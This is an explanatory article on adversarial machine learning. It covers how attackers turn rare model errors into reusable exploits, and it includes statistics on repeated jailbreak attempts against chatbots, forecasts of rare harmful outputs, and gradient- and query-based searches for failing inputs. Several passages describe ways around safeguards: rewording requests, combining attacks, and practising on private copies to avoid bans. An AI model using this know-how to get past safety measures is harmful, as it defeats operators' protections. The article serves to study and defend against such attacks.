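# How attackers turn rare AI errors into repeatable exploits

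## What an error rate measures, and what changes when an attacker chooses the inputs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their rules from examples rather than from a programmer. They filter spam, flag suspicious payments, look for prohibited images on social media and unlock phones by recognising the owner's face. Developers usually describe a system's quality by its error rate, the share of ordinary inputs it gets wrong, which is very small for many systems.

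A low error rate protects well against accidents but much less well against people who gain from the errors. A failing input is one on which the system makes the wrong decision. A fraudster trying to get past a payment check may need only one, if they can find it and send it, or close variations on it, many times. An exploit is a failing input that works reliably enough to reuse, or a recipe for making such inputs. A system with a very low error rate can still be open to exploits because of how developers measure that rate.

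### How developers measure an error rate

Developers collect a large number of examples and attach the right answer to each. They train the model on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. Then they run the finished model on the test set and count the mistakes:

error rate = wrong answers ÷ test inputs

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small labelled photographs, has a test set of 10,000 images. A model that mislabels 200 of them has an error rate of 2% and an accuracy of 98%.

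A system that is 99.9% accurate on a test has an error rate of 0.1%. If it later receives inputs like those in the test, it will get about one in a thousand wrong over the long run. A mail provider that runs a filter with this error rate on a million messages a day should expect about a thousand mistakes daily, but can't tell from the rate which messages the filter will get wrong. The measured rate is also only an estimate. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% will make no mistakes in more than a third of tests with 1,000 inputs, so a test of that size with no errors is weak evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%.

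### Two assumptions about the inputs

Moving from the test set to real use takes two assumptions. Statisticians bundle them under the abbreviation i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

"Identically distributed" means that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs, with the same mix of easy and hard cases. This often fails even without an attacker. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, give the example of a model that is given pictures from a different camera, and they note that a system with high accuracy on curated photographs may do worse on casual phone snapshots. An attacker picks inputs because they are unusual. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe spammers who misspell the words that filters associate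 with spam, or who put the whole message into an image. Pirates get copyrighted video past automatic checks by cropping it or by filming a television screen. Such inputs may be almost absent from the test set, so the test result would look the same whether the system's error rate on them was 5% or 95%.

"Independent" means that each input is chosen without regard to the others. Ordinary users behave roughly this way, since someone who uploads a holiday photograph is not reacting to the system's verdict on a stranger's, so one mistake does not make the next more likely. An attacker reacts to the system's answers, trying something else when the system blocks an input and resending any input that gets through. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), a position paper on this problem, describes the simplest version, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until one fails and then repeats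 that one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every input in the sequence could have come from the test set, yet if the system always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong every time from the first mistake onwards.

The assumptions can fail separately. Someone who walks up to a face-recognition camera once, wearing glasses with a pattern that confuses it, presents an unusual input but has no earlier answers to learn from. Goodfellow complained that most research up to 2019 had dealt with unusual inputs but still assumed that inputs were independent, so the resulting defences did nothing to stop attackers from repeating an input that had worked.

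### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Average-case reliability is how often a system is right on inputs from normal use. A test set measures it if both assumptions hold. Worst-case reliability is how well the system does on inputs an opponent would choose.

A model that rarely fails on random inputs can still fail often when an attacker chooses them. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error rate was below one in 100 million. More random testing doesn't solve this, because finding failures establishes only a minimum number of failing inputs, and a security guarantee needs a maximum. If an attacker can send any input, the worst-case reliability of almost any real system is zero, because one failing input is enough. Worst-case reliability is therefore useful only when combined with some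 limit on what the attacker can do.

Researchers measure reliability under attack with a score usually called adversarial robustness. For each image in the test set, a program searches for the small change that most misleads the model, often with a fixed limit on how much any pixel may change. The score is the share of images the model still labels correctly. It falls between the average case and the worst case, because the program looks for the worst change to each image, but the images themselves are chosen at random. If a model scores 60%, then for four images in ten the program found a small change that fools it. An attacker who must use one particular image may fail, but an attacker who can choose the image can pick one that works. Goodfellow therefore calls the metric "not truly worst case".

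This measure has other weaknesses. The search for the worst change is only approximate, so a poor search makes a model look sturdier than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. The limit on the size of the change also excludes many changes that cause errors. The best defence of the time for images of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within the usual limit. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background around each digit, the model got every image wrong. When they drew a line across the image in a random direction, which left the digit readable to a person, the model made an error after a median of six attempts.

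Raising the score can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened image model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The five authors did not fully agree on what developers should aim for instead. According to the main text, a higher ordinary error rate is a loss of security, and a classifier with mistakes spread over more of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the five, dissented in a subsection of his own. He argued that the volume of errors mostly does not matter under attack, and that what matters includes whether they are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable. He seems to be right about reuse, since a system with one failing input that every fraudster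 knows is less secure than a system with thousands that nobody can find.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers call the inputs in these attacks adversarial examples, but they disagree about how broadly the term applies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as altered samples that resemble the original but change the model's prediction. Gilmer and colleagues use a broader definition from earlier work by Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the input needs no special properties as long as an adversary supplied it.

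One example is a novelty phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People enjoyed fooling it and posted the results, including an unaltered photograph of a granola bar. The mistake would have been an ordinary test error if a user had taken the photograph out of curiosity, but the same photograph is an attack when someone takes it to fool the app.

With the resemblance requirement gone, the question becomes how much freedom the attacker has. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five grades.

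| Grade | What the attacker may send | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with alterations that no person could detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving change | A given input with any alteration that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for genuine | A television advertisement with sounds that trigger a voice assistant |
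| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam, which must still advertise, or malware, which must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Much of the research had concentrated on changes too small to notice. Its usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. In their other cases, how well an attacker must hide the changes depends on who is watching. People watching a pirated boxing match want the stream to work, so they put up with a badly cropped picture. Someone attacking a voice assistant has to be more careful, because the owner might hear something odd and step in. A phone thief doesn't need to hide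 anything, because nobody else is watching.

The grades also differ in who picks the starting point, which directly affects how useful an error rate is. The pirate has to get one particular match past the detector, but a spammer can usually send any wording that still sells the product, and so can drop every version the filter catches.

### Threat models and access

Security engineers describe such conditions in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows, can do and risks. An error rate that is adequate under one threat model can be useless under another, as two of Goodfellow's examples show.

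Suppose a guard at the door of a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face-recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people with access. An intruder who has to try out trick glasses at the door risks arrest with each failure. The robustness score is informative here, because few people will want to try if few faces can get through with any glasses. If the same system is on sale, however, the intruder's organisation can buy a copy, test glasses against it in private and send someone to the door only with a pair that works. The score still gives a rough idea of how many people could get through, so a good score means the organisation will find it harder to recruit one of them, but it no longer deters experiments.

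The other example is a fake-image detector that is right 99% of the time. Many different fakes would do the damage a propagandist wants, and only one has to pass. The propagandist can keep uploading them from anonymous accounts at almost no risk, and the detector's approval may make the one that passes more credible.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a system. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's answers. Each input the system answers is a query, and the operator may log, limit or charge for queries. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can examine and test it in private. NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything between the extremes. A sealed commercial product falls in between, since the buyer may never see the model's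 internal values but can try inputs all day unobserved. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Developers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system would fare against the strongest attacker.

Attackers also benefit from moving second. Once a developer releases a fixed model, attackers can shape their inputs around its particular mistakes. If attackers had to commit to a method first, the developer could collect samples of its output and train a model to catch them.

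A threat model should also cover what happens after the model's decision. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal to subtly alter number plates so that traffic cameras misread them. They point out that where people review the photographs, a misreading would only guarantee that a human looks at the picture.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A system that decides what to let through can wrongly accept something it should have stopped, such as a fraudulent payment or an intruder, or wrongly reject something legitimate. Attackers usually want wrong acceptances, because those get them the money or access they are after. But NIST's taxonomy also includes availability attacks, which disrupt a service for its other users, and an attacker with that aim might welcome wrong rejections.

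The overall error rate combines false positives and false negatives. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a fraud detector that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time and stops no fraud. The terms can also mislead, because which error helps an attacker depends on the system. An intruder at a door that admits only listed staff wants the face-recognition system to match them to someone on the list, which is a false positive. A banned fan at a stadium that bars listed troublemakers wants the system to miss the match, which is a false negative. Either error lets in someone who should have been kept out.

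Developers can usually trade false rejections for false acceptances, or the reverse, by moving the threshold for accepting an input. Biometric systems, which recognise people by fingerprint, face or similar traits, tend to have strict thresholds because a phone's owner who is wrongly rejected can just try again. Designers of spam filters tolerate more false acceptances, the error spammers want, because losing an important email is worse than seeing an advertisement.

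Biometric standards also set different limits for chance and deliberate wrong acceptances. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the tests that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, uses to certify fingerprint and face readers for signing in. At the highest level, a laboratory recruits 245 test subjects, and the rate of wrong acceptances must stay below 1 in 10,000, with an allowance for sampling error. The laboratory measures this rate by comparing one person's samples with another person's stored record, so nobody is trying to fool the reader. The FIDO Alliance states that the result gives no information about a dedicated attack. It requires a separate test for that, with 14 kinds of fake, and the limit at the same level is 7%, which is 700 times as high.

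NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give the same two figures, 1 in 10,000 for impostors who make no effort to imitate the user and under 7% for fakes. Because the 1 in 10,000 figure does not account for active impersonation, NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds. Even the 7% figure covers only the fakes that a laboratory chose to build, and an attacker can use a different kind.

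## How many tries it takes to find a failure

The simplest way to find a failing input is to keep trying at random. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of getting the decision the attacker wants, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance of failing N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, so:

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The average number of tries up to the first success is 1/p.

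The FIDO Alliance's strictest limit for chance matches between two people's fingerprints or faces is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who tries blindly will need 10,000 tries on average. The chance of success reaches 50% after about 6,930 tries and 95% after about 30,000. The average is higher than the 50% mark because some attackers are very unlucky, and 37% will still have failed after 10,000 tries. Past failures don't bring success any closer, so someone who has failed 5,000 times should still expect to need another 10,000 tries.

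A program that sends one input a second can make 10,000 tries in under three hours, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is safe only if something limits the number of tries. A phone that asks for a passcode after five failed matches leaves a thief about a 0.05% chance of a false match. The same limit per account protects a website much less if attackers can open accounts freely, since 2,000 accounts with five tries each add up to 10,000 tries. An operator who expects a million hostile tries and wants less than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds needs a failure rate below about 1 in 100 million per try.

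### What a clean test can rule out

When n independent tests produce no failures, testers usually estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, p, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With that failure rate, n tests would still produce no failures 5% of the time. The solution is close to 3/n. A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, and at that rate an attacker would need only about 330 tries on average to cause a failure.

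Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, an attacker also needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, so testers who choose inputs at random have to try about as often as the attackers will. The operator who expects a million hostile tries would need to test about 300 million inputs.

The bound varies a little with convention. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI chatbot produce harmful material that its developers trained it to refuse. In two of the tests, an attack achieved none of its 100 goals. The paper gives 3.6% as the upper limit on the attack's success rate, where the rule above gives 3%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% of the probability above the limit.

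Zhang and colleagues also had a problem with counting tries. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The researchers had at first turned this randomness off, and one of their attacks sent an identical request every time, so its 100 recorded tries per goal amounted to a single try. They turned the randomness back on and reran all the tests. The formula for N tries applies only if something differs between tries, either in the input or in how the system responds to it.

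### When some goals are harder than others

So far p has been the same for every goal, but a chatbot may answer one harmful request a third of the time and another once in a million tries. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate at N tries, the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once in N tries at each. This rate depends on how the chances of success are spread across the goals, as well as on their average.

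Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SABER, assumes that each goal has its own p and that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and the average p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many goals have a p close to zero, and a smaller α means more such goals.

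A goal with success chance p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that survive, and for large N the result simplifies to:

attack success rate at N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in brackets doesn't change with N, so α alone determines how quickly the surviving share shrinks.

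Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The average success chance is then about 9%, so an attacker who tries each goal once reaches about 9% of them. The bracket comes to about 1.69, so the attacker reaches about 73% of goals within 100 tries per goal and 89% within 1,000. If every goal had the same 9% chance, 100 tries would reach 99.99% of them. When the chances differ, the attacker reaches the easy goals quickly and then spends most of the effort on hard ones. Each tenfold increase in tries leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unreached.

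This slowdown matters to an attacker who needs to achieve one particular goal, like the pirate who has to get one boxing match past a copyright detector, but it doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any success. Feng and colleagues also work out the case where the attacker picks a random goal for each try. Each try then has the average 9% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is back to 99.99%.

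Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although they remark at one point that it grows fast. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker needs about 6,600 tries per goal to succeed on 95% of goals. Doubling both parameters keeps the average success rate per try at 9% but leaves fewer goals with rates near zero, so the attacker needs only about 330 tries per goal.

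A comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that the average share of tries a defence stops can reveal little about how many goals attackers eventually reach. On one model, a defence called SAGE, which instructs the chatbot to judge a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of tries. A separate filter stopped 95.6%. If all goals had been equally hard, 100 tries would have reached about 18% of them against SAGE and 99% against the filter. The attackers actually reached 12 goals out of 100 against SAGE and 10 against the filter. The filter failed repeatedly on a few goals, while SAGE's failures were spread more thinly.

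Other work finds the same pattern without relying on SABER. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) covers repeated attempts at both mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average over all problems shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some problems have success chances very close to zero. One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard goals, and its average didn't follow the power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) drops the Beta distribution and describes only the goals where the model is safest. If some goals have success chances arbitrarily close to zero, the share that survives N attempts shrinks as a power of N. If even the hardest goal has some minimum chance of success, that share eventually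 shrinks exponentially and the attacker succeeds at every goal much sooner.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

SABER saves testers from running every goal thousands of times. Feng and colleagues try each goal n times, estimate α from the results, and record the share of goals for which every try failed. They multiply that share by (n/N)^α to predict the share that will still be unachieved after N tries. If 27% of goals are unachieved after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 11% should be unachieved after 1,000.

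Researchers tested whether 100 tries could predict an attack's success rate at 1,000 tries. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing chatbots. They ran three attacks on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and used two automated judges to decide whether an answer was harmful, which made 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination, they collected 10,000 tries per request to establish the true success rates, then made the prediction from 100 tries chosen at random.

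The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. This figure is in the abstract and matches the average of the 12 individual errors in the results, though the introduction gives 1.25. The obvious alternative, using each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, when by the rule above its p could still be as high as 3%.

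This test favoured SABER because the 100 tries came from the same pool as the true rates and used the same requests and attacks. When Feng and colleagues estimated α from only 80 of the requests, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. SABER also tends to underestimate the risk. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and in the worst of them it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

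The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute some of the misfit to unusually many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. They also give a version of the formula in which the success rate levels off below 100%, as it will if some goals are impossible. It's hard to tell from a small test whether such a ceiling exists. When Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE with 100 tries at each of 100 goals, every try failed for 78 goals on one model and 85 on another. Some of those goals may be impossible, and others may have a p of 1%, in which case 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

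Ranking attacks by their success on the first try can also mislead developers about which is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared a simple attack that makes random variations of a request with one in which a specially trained model writes the attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attack did better on the first try, but the random one overtook it at 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the trained one. The fitted values of α and β explain the reversal. They imply that the trained attack had a higher average chance of success, about 27% compared with 15%, but also had many more goals on which it almost never worked.

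### The riskiest query in a deployment

The work so far tests a fixed list of goals, with many tries at each. A company about to release a chatbot has a slightly different problem. It can test only a few thousand queries, but it wants to know how bad the worst will be among the millions of different queries it will receive.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses extreme-value theory for this problem. This branch of statistics deals with the largest values in a sample, and hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the behaviour of concern. These probabilities are useful even when no test query has caused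 a failure, because they distinguish a query with a chance of one in 10,000 from one with a chance of one in a billion.

The researchers then look at the ten riskiest test queries. They convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the score against how rare it is for a query to be at least that risky. Extreme-value theory suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend that line to the much rarer queries that a large deployment will contain.

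The straight line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4, so the exponent halves. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10^−2, and one in 100,000 will reach 10^−1. So even if the worst query in the test failed only once in 10,000 answers, we would expect some query in a deployment of 100,000 to fail one time in ten.

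To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability measured among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value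 method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they lead developers to release systems they should have fixed.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query in a deployment gets a harmful answer when each query is sent once. The first formula in this section gives this chance if each query has its own p. The chance can be high even when no query reliably gets a harmful answer, because many small chances add up.

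The main experiments count only a single fixed sentence as harmful, which is a weakness because a model can give the same information in many different words. Jones and colleagues did this because measuring the real probability of a harmful answer means sampling many answers to every query. They also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which any answer containing a key term counted as harmful. In that check, their method correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases.

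### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the real probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

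The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of including even one failure.

The researchers also measured how many failures people miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five openly available models and compared each model's most predictable answer to a request with 10,000 answers sampled at random. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

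| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models look identical after one answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. These are small models, so the percentages may not apply to the most capable chatbots. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request, some of the failures could be judging errors even if the judge is rarely wrong.

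Harmless-looking changes in wording also greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. One request to Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer in its original wording and a 19% chance in the riskiest of the 25 versions. An attacker who tries different wordings may therefore need far fewer tries than one who repeats the same request, and a tester who measures only one wording can misjudge the risk by several powers of ten.

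Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among queries they had held back, and report that the forecasts were accurate. This is weaker support for forecasting than the results from Jones and colleagues. Angell's team split 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. Most of the original requests would have had reworded versions in both groups. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, so developers can use it on their own models but outsiders can't use it on closed ones.

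### Where the forecasts fail

All of these forecasts assume that future inputs will resemble the ones already tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others and were too low by a factor of about 60.

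Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecasting failures to two conditions that forecasts depend on. The highest scores have to keep following a straight line well beyond the test data, and for many distributions they don't. The test set also has to include the kinds of input that will turn out to be worst. Suppose a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. They argue that if a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for it. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world.

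Attackers make the second condition harder to meet, because they look for kinds of input that the testers left out. Jones and colleagues didn't test changes in the type of query and described their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. Feng and colleagues warn that their values of α and β may change if the set of requests or the attack changes. Against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that a published attack reached 3% of goals in 100 tries. Combining that attack's repeated tries with a second known technique reached 67% in 100 tries, although only 24% of goals yielded answers with practically useful detail. Testers who had measured only the first attack would have had no data for predicting the success rate of the second. The formulas also assume that attackers ignore the answers they get, and an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next input can need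 far fewer tries than 1/p.

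## How attackers search faster than chance

If a fraction p of inputs cause failures, an attacker who guesses at random needs 1/p tries on average to find one, so making failures a thousand times rarer makes the search a thousand times longer. The gain is much smaller against an attacker who learns from each answer. Suppose one input in a million fails, and the attacker can ask yes/no questions that each rule out half of the remaining inputs. Twenty questions are enough, because halving a million twenty times leaves about one. If the developer cuts the failure rate to one in a billion, the attacker needs only ten more. Real systems don't answer such convenient questions, so real searches take longer, by an amount that depends on where the failures lie and how much the system's responses reveal about them.

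### Why rare failures can be close by

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A list of n numbers marks a point in a space with n dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

If failures are rare, it seems natural to expect a typical input to be far from any of them. In a space with many dimensions, this can be wrong. The clearest case is the standard normal distribution, in which each of the n numbers comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let µ be the probability that a random input from this distribution is an error. By a theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within this distance of an error:

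−Φ⁻¹(µ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 1% of such numbers are below −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 2.33. That is short compared with the typical length of an input, which is about √n, or 100 if n is 10,000.

| Error rate (µ) | Average wait when guessing blindly | Half of all inputs lie within | Typical length of an input |
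|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 tries | 2.33 of an error | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million tries | 4.75 of an error | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion tries | 6.00 of an error | 100 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance. The formula gives the largest possible distance from the median input to the nearest error for a given error rate, which occurs when all errors lie beyond a single flat boundary. For example, a system with a 1% error rate might fail on every input whose first number is above 2.33. The median input then has a first number of 0, so it is 2.33 from the nearest error.

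An attacker who changes inputs at random gains little from being this close to the boundary, because a random change spreads over all 10,000 dimensions and only about a hundredth of its length points towards the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can put the whole change into it. If the boundary runs diagonally, so that every number in the input counts equally, a total change of 2.33 alters each number by only about 0.023.

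*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with images the size of those in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 numbers each. A simple model with a flat boundary makes errors on 1% of the noisy versions of an image. The noisy versions typically lie about 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point by 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than most of the noisy versions.

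Similar results hold for inputs made of bits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied strings of n bits, all equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 bits, while two random strings differ in about 5,000. Changing 234 bits raises the error rate to 99%. These figures assume the arrangement of errors that is hardest to exploit, such as a classifier that fails only on strings with unusually many ones. About 1% of strings have more than 5,116 ones, and a typical string has 5,000, so an attacker can cause an error in a typical string by turning 117 zeros into ones.

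*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the artificial dataset on which attackers found errors at rates below one in 100 million. Networks had to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere around it, of radius 1.3. One network trained on 50 million points and then made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The researchers then ran a guided search that could move only along the surface of a sphere, so every point it tried was a legitimate input with a known right answer. It found errors on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

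A second, simpler network had a calculated error rate of about 10^−20. Someone testing a billion random points a second would wait about 3,000 years for an error, but a guided search could find errors close to ordinary points. The same kind of network trained on 50 million points instead of one million learned the boundary exactly and made no errors. The search also found no errors in the first type of network in spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions.

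### How far the geometry applies to real data

Real photographs, voices and payments don't follow a normal distribution, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their results don't cover them. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that the assumptions behind these theorems fail if data are confined to small regions. For a robust classifier to be possible, the classes must also be far enough apart, which is generally too hard to check for real images.

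A test on handwritten digits suggests that real classifiers are much easier to fool than geometry requires at their error rates. Gilmer, Metz and their co-authors constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away from them on average. They also trained an ordinary network, which had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate the limit that geometry sets on robustness for a real collection of images. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), they concluded that this limit explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. Developers may therefore be able to make errors more distant without first making them rarer.

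The theorem does apply to one kind of realistic input. If someone adds normally distributed noise to a photograph, the noisy versions follow a normal distribution whatever photographs in general look like. Ford and colleagues tested five image models this way and found that the distance from noisy images to errors was close to the maximum the theorem allows. In one example, a model mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy versions. The noisy versions typically lay 31.4 from the original, but a directed search found an image only 0.189 away that the model also classified as a poodle. A model that makes even rare mistakes on noisy images therefore has errors much closer to the clean images than the noisy ones typically are.

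Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that an error exists within some distance. It doesn't show which direction to search, and a 10,000-dimensional space has a great many. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Attackers use approximate searches instead, which can miss an error that exists.

### What guides a search

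A search beats guessing when the attacker can tell which failed attempts were close. If every failed attempt gets the same refusal, a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. Most classifiers score each possible answer and choose the highest-scoring one, and these scores shift gradually as the input changes.

An attacker with white-box access can calculate, all at once, how the score responds to a small change in each input number. This list of responses is called the gradient, and developers use the same calculation to train models. The gradient gives the attacker a direction to search in, which the geometric argument does not. The search takes a small step in that direction, checks that the total change is within the allowed limit, and repeats. The searches on the nested spheres took at most 1,000 steps from each starting point.

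An attacker who can see only a model's scores has to estimate which way to change the input. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a method from 1992 that makes small random changes to an input in opposite directions and compares the two scores. Averaging the results from many such pairs gives an approximate gradient. This takes many more queries than calculating the gradient directly, which gives the operator more chances to notice. But it sometimes works better than using the exact gradient, because a defence can make the exact gradient useless without removing the model's errors.

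Many deployed systems return only a yes or a no, so each answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information. The attacker learns most from inputs near the line between acceptance and rejection, and can locate that line by trying inputs between one that was accepted and one that was rejected. Operators who explain their rejections reveal more, as fraudsters have found.

Attackers can search on a model of their own instead of querying the target. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing models, notes that some services ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks. Such bans don't stop attackers who practise on a private copy, like the intruder testing glasses, because the service receives only the one query that works.

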